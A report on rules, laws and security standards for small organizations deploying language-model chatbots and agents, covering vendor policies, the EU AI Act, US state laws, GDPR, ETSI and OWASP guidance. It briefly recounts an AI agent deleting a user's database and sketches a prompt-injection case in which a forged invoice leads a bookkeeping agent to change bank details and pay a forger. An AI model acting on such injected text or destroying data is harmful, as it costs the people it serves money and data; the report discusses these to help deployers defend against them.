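Google and Microsoft also have rules for their own services. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas such as employment and housing unless a human supervises them. OpenAI has a similar rule on high-stakes actions. Microsoft's code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI service, introduced in 2023, made testing, human oversight and a feedback channel conditions of use, while OpenAI only recommends them. Both companies revise these documents, so the version in force when a deployer signs up may differ.

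An open-weight licence can contain similar rules, but they are much harder to enforce. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, incorporates an acceptable use policy and requires a user to delete the model if Meta terminates the licence for a breach. But a self-hosted model sends no requests to Meta, so Meta would normally be unable to detect the breach or switch the model off. Other developers release models under general software licences such as Apache 2.0, which contains no rules on safe use. An organization that hosts its own model can still follow most of OpenAI's advice, including testing, human review and limits on input.

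### Vendor rules as a baseline

As a baseline, the vendors' rules have the advantage of being free and current. Unlike the Australian small-business checklist, they also carry a real sanction. Several of the recommended steps pass all three tests. A hard spending limit, for instance, addresses a well-documented failure and takes minutes to set, and an outsider can inspect the setting.

The sanction is less effective at enforcing the most important requirement, because a vendor can monitor requests and answers but generally cannot see whether a qualified person read an answer before a client received it. The deployer has to keep evidence of that review itself, perhaps as a dated record of who approved each recommendation and what they changed.

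Vendors' rules also protect their own interests. One of the longest passages in OpenAI's policies prohibits customers from using its models to train competing ones. OpenAI justifies this on safety grounds, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but the rule does not protect a shop's customers. The guides cover false answers about refunds, the largest item in the shop's estimated losses, only through general advice on testing and limitations. A vendor is unlikely to cut off the shop's access over such an honest mistake, however often the chatbot repeats it.

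The rules are weakest for organizations that buy through a chatbot supplier. Anthropic's policy formally binds even the end users of products built on Claude, but a shop that has signed only its supplier's contract may not know the policy exists. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must investigate suspected misuse and apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards. An application that only builds a model into its own features does not need approval, but OpenAI's other rules still apply. Most chatbot suppliers probably fall into that group, so the shop should not assume that OpenAI has vetted its chatbot.

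The supplier normally holds the vendor account and the API key, so the shop cannot rotate the key, cap spending or add user identifiers, and any warning email goes to the supplier. If people abuse another customer's chatbot and the supplier sends no user identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the supplier's whole account, which would also shut down the shop's chatbot.

The shop can still test the answers, disclose that the chatbot is an AI and give customers a way to report problems. For the rest, it needs the supplier to tell it in writing which vendor's model the chatbot uses, whether it sends user identifiers, who receives the vendor's warnings and what happens during a suspension. If the supplier refuses to name the vendor, the shop cannot find out which usage policy applies.

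## Legal duties that apply to small deployers

A small deployer has to follow the law where it is based, and often where its customers live, whichever vendor it uses. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its heaviest duties. Older laws on consumers, employment and personal data also apply to language models, and they probably matter more for most small deployers.

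### Provider or deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which means it decides what the system is for and how to use it. It does not need technical control over the system. An organization can be both a provider and a deployer, and it remains responsible if it hires a freelancer to run the system.

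An online shop that subscribes to a supplier's ready-made chatbot is normally a deployer, and the supplier is the provider. A shop that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A shop that pays a developer to build one is also a provider, because the definition includes systems an organization has had developed. Aesthetify, a German cosmetic-treatment company whose contractor built its chatbot, would probably count as a provider today.

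It is less clear whether a shop becomes a provider when it only renames a ready-made chatbot. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* explains that a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it. A chatbot that tracks parcels, however, is not high-risk. In the Commission's example, the company becomes a provider after it both renames the system and modifies it, for instance with new training data. Adding a returns policy and a system prompt looks more like ordinary set-up. The shop can avoid most of the difficulty by agreeing in writing with its supplier who will carry out the provider's duties, and then checking that this happens.

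CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, classifies a company as a deployer if its recruiter uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise CVs and then judges each candidate personally. If the company instead builds a Copilot agent that scores and shortlists candidates, it may become the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties. A small firm could easily do this without noticing that its legal position had changed.

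The Act also applies outside the EU. A British or American provider has to comply if people in the EU use its system's output, although the Commission excludes incidental or unforeseeable use.

### Duties by date

The Act applies in stages. These are the duties most likely to affect a small deployer.

| Applies from | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Avoid prohibited practices | Everyone |
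| 2 February 2025, softened on 27 July 2026 | Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers |
| 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Mark generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | Providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | Deployers |
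| 2 December 2026 | Avoid two newly prohibited practices, involving sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | Everyone |
| 2 December 2027 | Supervise high-risk uses (Article 26) | Deployers |

Most of the prohibited practices, such as social scoring, have little to do with a small firm's work. A small firm is probably most likely to violate the Act accidentally by using software that infers employees' emotions from their voices or faces, which the Act bans at work except for medical or safety reasons. A deployer violates the newest bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

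The literacy duty used to require organizations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but the amended article expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) recommends keeping records of the measures taken. For the charity of 12, a one-hour briefing on false answers and confidential case notes, with a dated attendance list, would probably be enough.

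Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as health or public services. They can omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text's substance and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. Correcting spelling does not count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The charity could therefore publish an AI-drafted article on benefit rules without a label if a qualified worker had checked the rules and the charity took editorial responsibility.

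The EU's definition of a deepfake includes realistic images of people who don't exist, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). A shop that advertises a coat with a picture of an AI-generated person wearing it may therefore have to label the picture.

A shop that is the provider of its own chatbot must also mark the chatbot's text and make a means of detecting the mark available. It may rely on the model vendor's marking, but it remains responsible for showing that the marking complies. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) advises such providers to obtain warranties and evidence from the vendor, which a shop of 20 people has little power to demand. William Fry reads the guidelines as exempting translations from marking, while CMS lists translations among the outputs that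 require it. The marking duty is a good reason for a small firm to buy a chatbot instead of building one.

### When a chatbot is obviously AI

The provider of a chatbot does not have to tell users that it is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. To apply this exception, the provider first identifies who is likely to use the chatbot, including people outside its target audience. It then considers whether an average member of that group would realise, in the circumstances, that the chatbot is AI.

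The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, and because chatbots increasingly write like humans. A provider cannot use the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others for whom the interaction is less obvious. An online shop can hardly rule these people out, and the Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that need a notice. An internal assistant for properly trained staff is exempt, so the charity's assistant needs no notice.

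One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission suggests wording such as "You are interacting with an AI system". A clause in the terms and conditions, a general statement that the website uses AI, or simply calling the chatbot an "assistant" is common but not enough on its own. The chatbot must also answer truthfully when a customer asks whether it is human.

The Commission expects reminders during the conversation in riskier settings, such as complaints handling and financial or health advice. If the shop's chatbot handles disputed refunds, a label that stays visible throughout would be safer than a greeting that scrolls away.

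An agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. If the bookkeeping firm's agent emails a supplier about an invoice, the email should be labeled as coming from an AI and name the firm or client behind it. No notice is necessary if an employee properly reviews the draft and sends it personally, but the duty still applies if an employee could have reviewed it and didn't.

The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national authorities, so a customer or competitor could prompt an investigation.

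### High-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that matter most to small organizations, including recruiting and managing workers, scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Answering questions about parcels and paying invoices are not on the list. The charity would fall under the benefits category only if it assessed people on behalf of a public authority, so Anthropic's high-risk rules cover more of the charity's work than the Act does.

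Some systems used in these areas are exempt from the high-risk classification because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A system that sorts CVs into a searchable database may qualify, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

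From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will require the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person with the authority to oversee it. The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score creditworthiness, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire for this assessment.

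Systems already on the market by the start date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. CMS calls this a strategically valuable opportunity for businesses, but it is bad for job applicants, because an employer could keep using an old ranking tool indefinitely without any of Article 26's safeguards. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to the tool.

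### What small firms are spared

The Act contains no general exemption for small organizations. It offers small and medium-sized businesses, as the EU defines them, four main kinds of relief:

- Providers of high-risk systems may use a simplified form for their technical documents.
- The same providers may run a simpler quality management system, if they have no partner or linked companies.
- Small firms get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can test new systems under an authority's supervision.
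- The maximum fines are lower.

The first three are nearly useless to an online shop, because it develops no high-risk system. National sandboxes also need not open until 2 August 2027. The lower fines do help. A large company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. The same rule caps its fine for a prohibited practice at €140,000 (7% of turnover) instead of €35 million.

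Mishcon de Reya and William Fry quote the €15 million figure without mentioning the lower ceiling for small firms, which could frighten a small owner unnecessarily. CMS mentions the lower ceiling but presents it as new, although small firms already had it. The 2026 amendment extended most of it to companies with up to 749 staff.

The ceiling may not protect charities and public bodies. The definition covers enterprises, meaning organizations engaged in economic activity, so a charity that sells nothing may fall outside it. A body that public authorities control is usually excluded.

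Small firms must still comply with the prohibitions, the literacy duty, the transparency rules and Article 26. White & Case concludes that the relief makes it easier for them to demonstrate compliance but removes few of the underlying requirements. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, welcomed the changes but complained that its members still lack templates and other practical tools. That criticism is fair, since a firm with no lawyer would gain more from a one-page form than from additional exceptions.

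### The United States

In the United States, these duties come from general federal laws and from state laws that vary. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by businesses of any size, whether a person or a chatbot carries them out. The Federal Trade Commission has no authority over most genuine charities, though state consumer laws may cover them. In 2025 the commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000.

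Several states regulate chatbots. Since 2019, California has prohibited bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something, and a clear disclosure avoids liability. Maine's 2025 law requires a clear notice whenever a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. California's separate law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, excludes bots used only for customer service. A notice that satisfies the EU guidelines should also satisfy the Maine and Utah laws and California's 2019 rule.

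The rules on automated decisions mostly concern employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. New York City requires employers that use certain screening tools to get an independent bias audit each year. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, but only to fairly large businesses. States revise these laws frequently, so this list will soon be out of date.

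In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious of the state laws. It required deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, notify the people affected and offer an appeal. Legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026, partly to give themselves another session to rewrite it. A firm that makes such decisions about people in Colorado should therefore get the current text and start date from the state attorney general rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

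Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove some of these duties. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a small deployer should treat a state law as binding unless Congress or a court has displaced it.

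### Size thresholds

American laws draw their lines in very different places, and some count revenue or customers instead of staff.

| Law | Organizations covered |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act; EU and UK data protection law | Any size |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Businesses of any size |
| Chatbot disclosure laws in California, Maine and Utah | Businesses of any size |
| New York City bias audits | Employers of any size |
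| Illinois rules on AI in employment | Employers with 1 or more staff |
| California rules on automated employment decisions | Employers with 5 or more staff |
| Federal law on race, sex, religion and disability discrimination at work | Employers with 15 or more staff |
| Federal law on age discrimination at work | Employers with 20 or more staff |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Any size, but with fewer duties for many deployers with under 50 staff |
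| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses with revenue above $26.625 million, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Texas privacy law | Mostly businesses too large to count as small under federal standards |

The eight-person bookkeeping firm would fall below both federal employment thresholds but would still have to follow the state rules if it were in Illinois or California. The 20-person shop meets every employment threshold in the table. Under the Colorado act as passed, a deployer with fewer than 50 staff was exempt from impact assessments and a formal risk programme only if it did not train the system on its own data and met other conditions.

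### Data protection in the EU and UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply whenever an organization puts personal data into a language model. The organization must have a legal basis, tell people what it does with their data, and use no more of it than it needs. The GDPR's exemptions for small organizations are narrow. As adopted, it exempts organizations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping a record of their processing, but not if the processing is more than occasional. An organization whose chatbot handles customers' messages every day would not qualify. The European Commission has proposed a broader exemption.

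The law also requires a written contract with any company that processes personal data on the organization's behalf. This helps when a supplier refuses to name its model vendor. The supplier needs the shop's authorization to pass customers' messages to that vendor, and the shop cannot sensibly authorize a company it can't identify. If the vendor is in the United States, the parties also need a recognised legal mechanism for sending the data there.

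The charity has stricter duties. Its case notes probably include health information, and the law requires an additional justification for using it. Before giving an assistant access to the notes, the charity should almost certainly complete a data protection impact assessment, which is a written account of what the system does with the data, what could go wrong and how the charity will reduce the risk. If a worker pastes a case note into an unapproved service, the charity may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and it must tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

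EU law also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing credit. The UK relaxed this rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people keep the right to an explanation, to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. Under either law, an employer should not count a manager's approval as human involvement if the manager approves every ranking without reading it.

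GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small firms. The shop with €2 million in turnover therefore faces a far higher maximum fine for mishandling customers' data than for hiding that its chatbot is AI. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so the maximum is not a realistic estimate of what the shop would pay. The EU was negotiating changes to the GDPR in the summer of 2026, but White & Case notes that they had not become law.

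### The online shop's list

Suppose the shop is in Ireland, sells to consumers in the EU and the UK, and sends a few parcels to the United States. The owner can work out the shop's duties by answering five questions in order.

The shop bought a ready-made chatbot and added its own returns policy, so the shop is a deployer and the supplier is the provider. The chatbot answers questions about orders, which is neither a prohibited nor a high-risk use. Some visitors could mistake it for a person, so it needs a notice that it is a chatbot. The AI Act places that duty on the supplier, but Anthropic's usage policy and Maine's law may place it on the shop too.

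The chatbot handles personal data, including names, addresses and orders, so the GDPR applies to the shop, as does the UK version for its British customers. A wrong answer could also mislead a buyer, and the courts in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases held the company responsible. In the EU, most people who buy goods online have 14 days to change their minds, so a chatbot that denied this would misstate a legal right.

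The shop's list for today is therefore:

1. Check that the chat window identifies the chatbot as AI before the first message, and remove any human name or photograph that suggests otherwise.
2. Brief the staff who work with the chatbot on its limits, and keep a dated note of the briefing.
3. Sign a data processing contract with the supplier that identifies the model vendor and covers any transfer of data abroad.
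4. Add the chatbot to the shop's privacy notice and its record of processing.
5. Give the chatbot only the customer data it needs, and decide who will report a breach within 72 hours.
6. Compare its answers on prices, delivery and returns with the shop's real terms and with customers' legal rights, and correct any that are wrong.

The supplier is responsible for marking the chatbot's output, but the shop should also ask for written confirmation that it does so. The shop does not have to register anything under the AI Act or prepare for the high-risk rules. That would change if the owner used the same software to rank applicants for a warehouse job.

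## Government codes of practice and small-business guides

The online shop's legal duties give its owner little idea of how to secure a chatbot. Governments have published voluntary advice, but it varies greatly in length and difficulty. A British code of practice has become a European standard with 72 provisions, while the Australian and New Zealand guide for small businesses has a checklist of nine statements.

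Many firms have not yet acted on such advice. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in its May newsletter that 31% of British businesses were adopting or exploring AI. Of those, 76% said they had no cyber security practices to manage the risks (DSIT, 2026).

### From the UK code to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, ranging from training staff to deleting data when a system is retired. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a nearly identical text as a European standard, EN 304 223, that December (ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025)). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. In July 2026 the British government still planned to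 update its own code to match, according to DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). A small firm should therefore probably use the ETSI version.

Both texts are voluntary. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement of the code and "should" as a recommendation. A firm that ignores a "shall" cannot truthfully claim to follow the code, but that alone does not break the law. A contract could make the provisions binding, and in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall expects organizations to refer to the standard when they buy from suppliers. The standard mentions the EU's AI Act only for reference, so following the standard does not prove compliance with the Act.

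Under the standard, a developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys or maintains one within its own infrastructure, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it accurate. One organization can hold all these roles. The bookkeeping firm, which buys its agent, is a system operator and probably also the custodian of its clients' ledgers.

Adding a returns policy to a bought chatbot might count as adapting it, which would make the shop a developer and subject it to up to 12 more requirements. The chatbot supplier can also be a system operator, because the definition includes companies that deploy AI for others under contract. ETSI does not explain how two system operators should divide the work, so the shop and its supplier need to agree on that themselves.

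### What a firm of eight would have to do

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall", and 36 of those apply to a system operator (37 if it employs developers). The table rates each of the 36 as easy, hard or unrealistic for the bookkeeping firm, assuming it has no technical staff. An easy requirement takes the owner less than a day. A hard one needs the supplier's cooperation or paid advice, and an unrealistic one needs engineers or access that the firm does not have. The ratings are judgements based on a literal reading of the provisions.

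| Rating | What the firm must do | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Include AI security in staff training, fit it to each job and keep staff up to date | 3 |
| Easy | Limit the agent's permissions, and choose controls in light of risk and cost | 2 |
| Easy | List its AI systems and connections, protect sensitive data and review who has access | 3 |
| Easy | Publish a policy on reporting security flaws | 1 |
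| Easy | Tell users about data use, proper use, limitations, unresolved threats and security updates | 5 |
| Easy | Pass on updates, and delete data when the system retires | 2 |
| Easy | Justify, control and explain any poorly documented component, and dispose securely of any model or training data it hands over | 4 |
| Hard | Assess the need and the risks, analyse threats and repeat the analysis when settings change | 3 |
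| Hard | Check external components and providers | 2 |
| Hard | Maintain technical measures that support human oversight | 1 |
| Hard | Prepare for AI-related disasters and incidents, and test the plans | 2 |
| Hard | Test before launch, log activity and announce model changes | 3 |
| Unrealistic | Ensure that the system withstands attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | 1 |
| Unrealistic | Run tools that track, authenticate and control versions of AI assets | 1 |
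| Unrealistic | Check and clean data and inputs when designing the model | 1 |
| Unrealistic | Follow secure supply chain processes for developing software | 1 |
| Unrealistic | Re-run evaluations on released models | 1 |

This gives 20 easy requirements, 11 hard and 5 unrealistic. These counts make the standard look more manageable than it is. Four of the easy requirements apply only if the firm picks a poorly documented component or hands over a model or training data, which it can avoid. An owner would also first have to find these 36 requirements among the 72. ETSI directs the text "solely to professionals" with enough experience to interpret it, which a bookkeeper does not have.

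The division between "shall" and "should" also fits small deployers poorly, because a baseline that copied only the "shall" provisions would leave out some of the most useful precautions. The standard requires an operator to publish a policy on security flaws and to keep logs, but does not require it to read them. It only recommends that the operator design the system so that people can oversee it and be able to restore a known good state, although a backup is what Jason Lemkin most needed when Replit's agent deleted his database.

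The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, and intended it as the basis for ETSI's own guide. Sotiropoulos gives examples for each provision, including some for a small retailer's chatbot. He would let a chatbot book appointments or order office supplies if staff can cancel them afterwards, but he wants a person to approve riskier actions beforehand. Payments by the bookkeeping firm's agent would count as riskier.

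### Four requirements in practice

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and what would limit the damage. ETSI requires this analysis and recommends that it cover attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants bad material in a model's training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about that data from a finished model. The bookkeeping firm trains no models, so it can do almost nothing about these attacks.

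The firm should still do the analysis, but with different contents. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every system the AI connects to, with its permissions there, and asking a security specialist what harm it could do with them. He would also ask what happens if the AI uses those connections in the wrong order. The firm could write a first version itself in an hour. If its agent reads emailed invoices, edits suppliers' records and releases payments, a forged invoice could get the agent to change a supplier's bank details and pay the forger. Removing the agent's permission to release payments would prevent that payment, provided that whoever approves payments checks the bank details. A dated page recording this reasoning would also give outsiders evidence to inspect.

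A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outsiders can report a security flaw and when they can expect a reply. For a small organization that develops a model, Sotiropoulos suggests a contact email on the website and a promise to respond within 48 hours. The bookkeeping firm could quickly publish the same policy, but it would struggle to reply within 48 hours over a holiday and would have to forward almost every report to its supplier.

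The recorded failures only weakly support requiring such a policy. Someone who noticed the API key on the Brazilian tyre shop's website could have used the address to warn the family, but a thief might easily have found the key first. An ordinary contact address for problems with the chatbot, which OpenAI also recommends, would serve most of the same purposes. Customers could also use it to report wrong answers about refunds.

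The requirement to re-run evaluations is the least realistic of the four as written. Evaluations test how well or how safely a model performs, and repeating a vendor's tests requires engineers. Sotiropoulos is more lenient. For a chatbot, he lets the organization, at each major upgrade, either consult the vendor's evaluations or run some that reflect its own use. The first option doesn't involve re-running any tests, and the vendor's results cannot show whether the chatbot knows the shop's returns period.

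Running its own tests would help the shop much more. It could keep a list of 30 common questions with correct answers and ask them again whenever the model changes. This is arguably an evaluation as ETSI uses the term. The bookkeeping firm could test with a folder of sample invoices, some with altered bank details, if its supplier offers a test mode that moves no money.

ETSI also requires operators to tell users before updating a model. Sotiropoulos recommends at least a month's notice and a preview of the same length. That is sensible for a business whose software depends on exactly how the model behaves, but few people asking about a parcel want a preview. The bookkeeping firm's users are its own staff, so one email to them is enough.

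Finding out about the change in time is harder. Developers must notify operators of security updates, but ETSI only recommends that they help operators prepare for other changes to a model. An operator can therefore be required to announce a change that nobody has told it about. The bookkeeping firm should ask its supplier to promise advance notice in the contract, then run its sample invoices through the new version before relying on it.

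### Weighing cost and proving compliance

One provision lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls for the risks they have identified. The bookkeeping firm could use it to reject a costly monitoring service that addresses a minor threat. On a strict reading, though, the provision applies only to controls that follow from the threat analysis. The duties to prepare an incident plan and re-run evaluations have no similar allowance.

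Relying on an organization's own risk tolerance is also a poor way to protect other people, because the charity could weigh the cost exactly as ETSI allows and still leave its clients exposed. In one example, Sotiropoulos rates prompt injection through documents, along with bias, as a high risk in recruitment but a low one when an application summarises internal documents. This could mislead the charity, whose case notes are internal documents but may contain emails from strangers. He warns elsewhere that summarising documents can expose an application to prompt injection. The charity should rate the risk by the possible harm to its clients.

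Small organizations may not be able to afford professional help. DSIT commissioned the research company Pye Tait to survey 50 businesses that sell AI security services. The businesses estimated prices for 236 services, of which 35% were free to the customer and 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organizations that develop AI or software. That seems optimistic for small deployers, because the figures do not separate small customers from large ones or show whether the free services would meet small deployers' needs.

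Compliance is also difficult to prove. ETSI's companion document TS 104 216, which is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). Several of the standard's requirements depend on words such as "thorough" and "comprehensive", which an owner and an assessor could easily interpret differently, although Hall, who works for DSIT, describes the requirements as clear and testable. Some of the security companies in DSIT's survey also found the language of the codes too general to implement. Before paying for a certificate, or accepting one from a supplier, an owner should find out whether ETSI has published the assessment document and whether the assessor used it.

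For a small deployer, the standard is probably most useful as a list of questions for its supplier. Sotiropoulos advises organizations to ask providers for evidence that they follow the code, and suggests that a small organization could request a simple self-assessment. The bookkeeping firm could ask how its supplier meets the five requirements that the firm cannot meet itself. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot's developers change model vendors because the old one will not put its data protections in the contract. A small organization has little power to negotiate, but it can sometimes switch vendors too.

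### The Australian and New Zealand guide

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide, published in January 2026, is much easier to use, and an owner could read it in half an hour. It covers cloud services such as ChatGPT and groups the risks into data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses at suppliers.

The table lists the statements in the guide's closing checklist. The evidence in the right-hand column is a suggestion and does not come from the guide.

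| What the owner confirms | Evidence an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| I understand the benefits and risks of AI | None |
| I know what information staff can safely share with the tool | A written list of what they may not enter |
| I have verified what data the tool collects and where it is stored | The vendor's data terms, saved with a date |
| I know who owns the data | The relevant clause in the contract |
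| I have confirmed whether the vendor will train models on our data | A dated screenshot of the settings |
| I know where and how to check the tool's output | A few answers with notes of what someone checked them against |
| I have given staff AI security training and advice | Course certificates or an attendance list |
| I have verified that the vendor is committed to security | A current certificate that covers the service |
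| I know how to handle an incident | A page of names, phone numbers and deadlines |

With this evidence added, eight of the nine statements become reasonable requirements for a small deployer. Their main weakness is that several cover what the owner knows instead of what anyone does. For example, the Australian lawyer who filed invented cases presumably knew where to look up real cases, and could have ticked the statement about checking output without having checked the filing.

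The statement about the vendor's security also needs care. The centre's two examples of what an owner might look for are ISO 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. A company can have its information security management independently certified against ISO 27001, but the certification does not cover whether a chatbot's answers are true. NIST does not certify anyone against its framework, so an owner normally has only the vendor's word that it follows the framework.

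The guide supports its advice with real incidents, but not all of them involve AI. It illustrates weaknesses at suppliers with an April 2024 breach at an education business that exposed the records of tens of thousands of students, parents and staff. A hacker got in because nobody had installed an available security update. The guide does not link the breach to an AI product, so the incident is a good reason to install updates but weak evidence about AI suppliers.

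A worked example includes three safeguards for customer chatbots. The business should collect only the data the chatbot needs, have a qualified person review legal, medical or financial answers before anyone acts on them, and choose a reputable vendor that is open about how it handles data and complies with privacy law. The vendor contract should cover data protection, notice of breaches and guaranteed uptime. The online shop's chatbot might ask for an order number and postcode but never a date of birth, and its answers about parcels don't need a qualified reviewer.

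The example doesn't mention testing the chatbot's answers about refunds before launch, which would probably help the shop more than any other precaution. The guide recommends monitoring AI systems and regularly reviewing the processes that use them, but a customer may rely on a wrong answer before a review catches it. It also gives no advice on telling customers that they are talking to AI, or on setting a spending limit.

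The guide's most serious omission is agents. It recommends involving a person in high-stakes decisions and restricting people's access by role, but it does not discuss which actions the software itself may take, what limits should apply to payments or how to stop an agent that goes wrong. None of the nine statements mentions human approval either, so the bookkeeping firm could truthfully confirm all nine even if its agent had emptied a client's account.

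ETSI's standard does better here because it requires operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs. But it addresses security, so it is weaker on false answers that involve no attacker and offers almost nothing on unfair decisions about people. It also has no provision for a spending limit, even though stolen usage is among the best-documented losses at small firms. An organization that followed both texts would still need the law on discrimination and the vendors' advice on spending.

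### Other official guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre refers readers to another government publication, *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which sets out six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. These practices fill some gaps in the cyber security guide, notably on testing and human control, but they are broad. An owner still has to decide what to test and which actions need a person's approval.

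Canada's cyber security centre publishes baseline controls for small and medium organizations. The controls predate today's chatbots, but they include backups, automatic updates and strong authentication, which a language model deployment still needs. The centre aims for about 80% of the benefit from 20% of the effort. ETSI's standard could use a similar principle, since it doesn't indicate which of its 36 requirements an eight-person firm should meet first.

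NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, organizes the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests more than 200 actions, far too many for a small deployer. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays, which are selections of security controls for particular kinds of AI system. One would cover organizations that use language-model assistants, much like the charity, and another would cover those that use a single agent, much like the bookkeeping firm. The overlays draw on a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements originally developed for US federal systems. A small firm would probably need its supplier to apply the overlays, or someone to condense them to a page.

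## The OWASP lists of security risks

ETSI's standard sets security requirements but doesn't rank the risks behind them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks such risks. Its best-known publication lists ten common weaknesses in websites. Since 2023 it has published a similar list for software built on large language models (LLMs), according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

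The third edition, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, came out on 3 August. OWASP (2026) wrote it for developers, architects, security teams and chief security officers, and an eight-person bookkeeping firm has none of them. The security company Citadelo notes that the document has also grown from 46 pages to 122.

Each entry in the list describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests remedies. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* accurately calls the list an awareness document, since it has no pass mark. If a supplier advertises its chatbot as compliant with the OWASP Top 10, the online shop should ask what the supplier has done about each of the ten risks.

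### The ten risks and who controls them

The 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight of them. The last column of the table is a judgement that assumes the deployer uses a hosted model through a supplier's product.

| 2026 rank (2025 rank) | Risk | What it means | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | Someone's text makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | Shared |
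| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | Shared |
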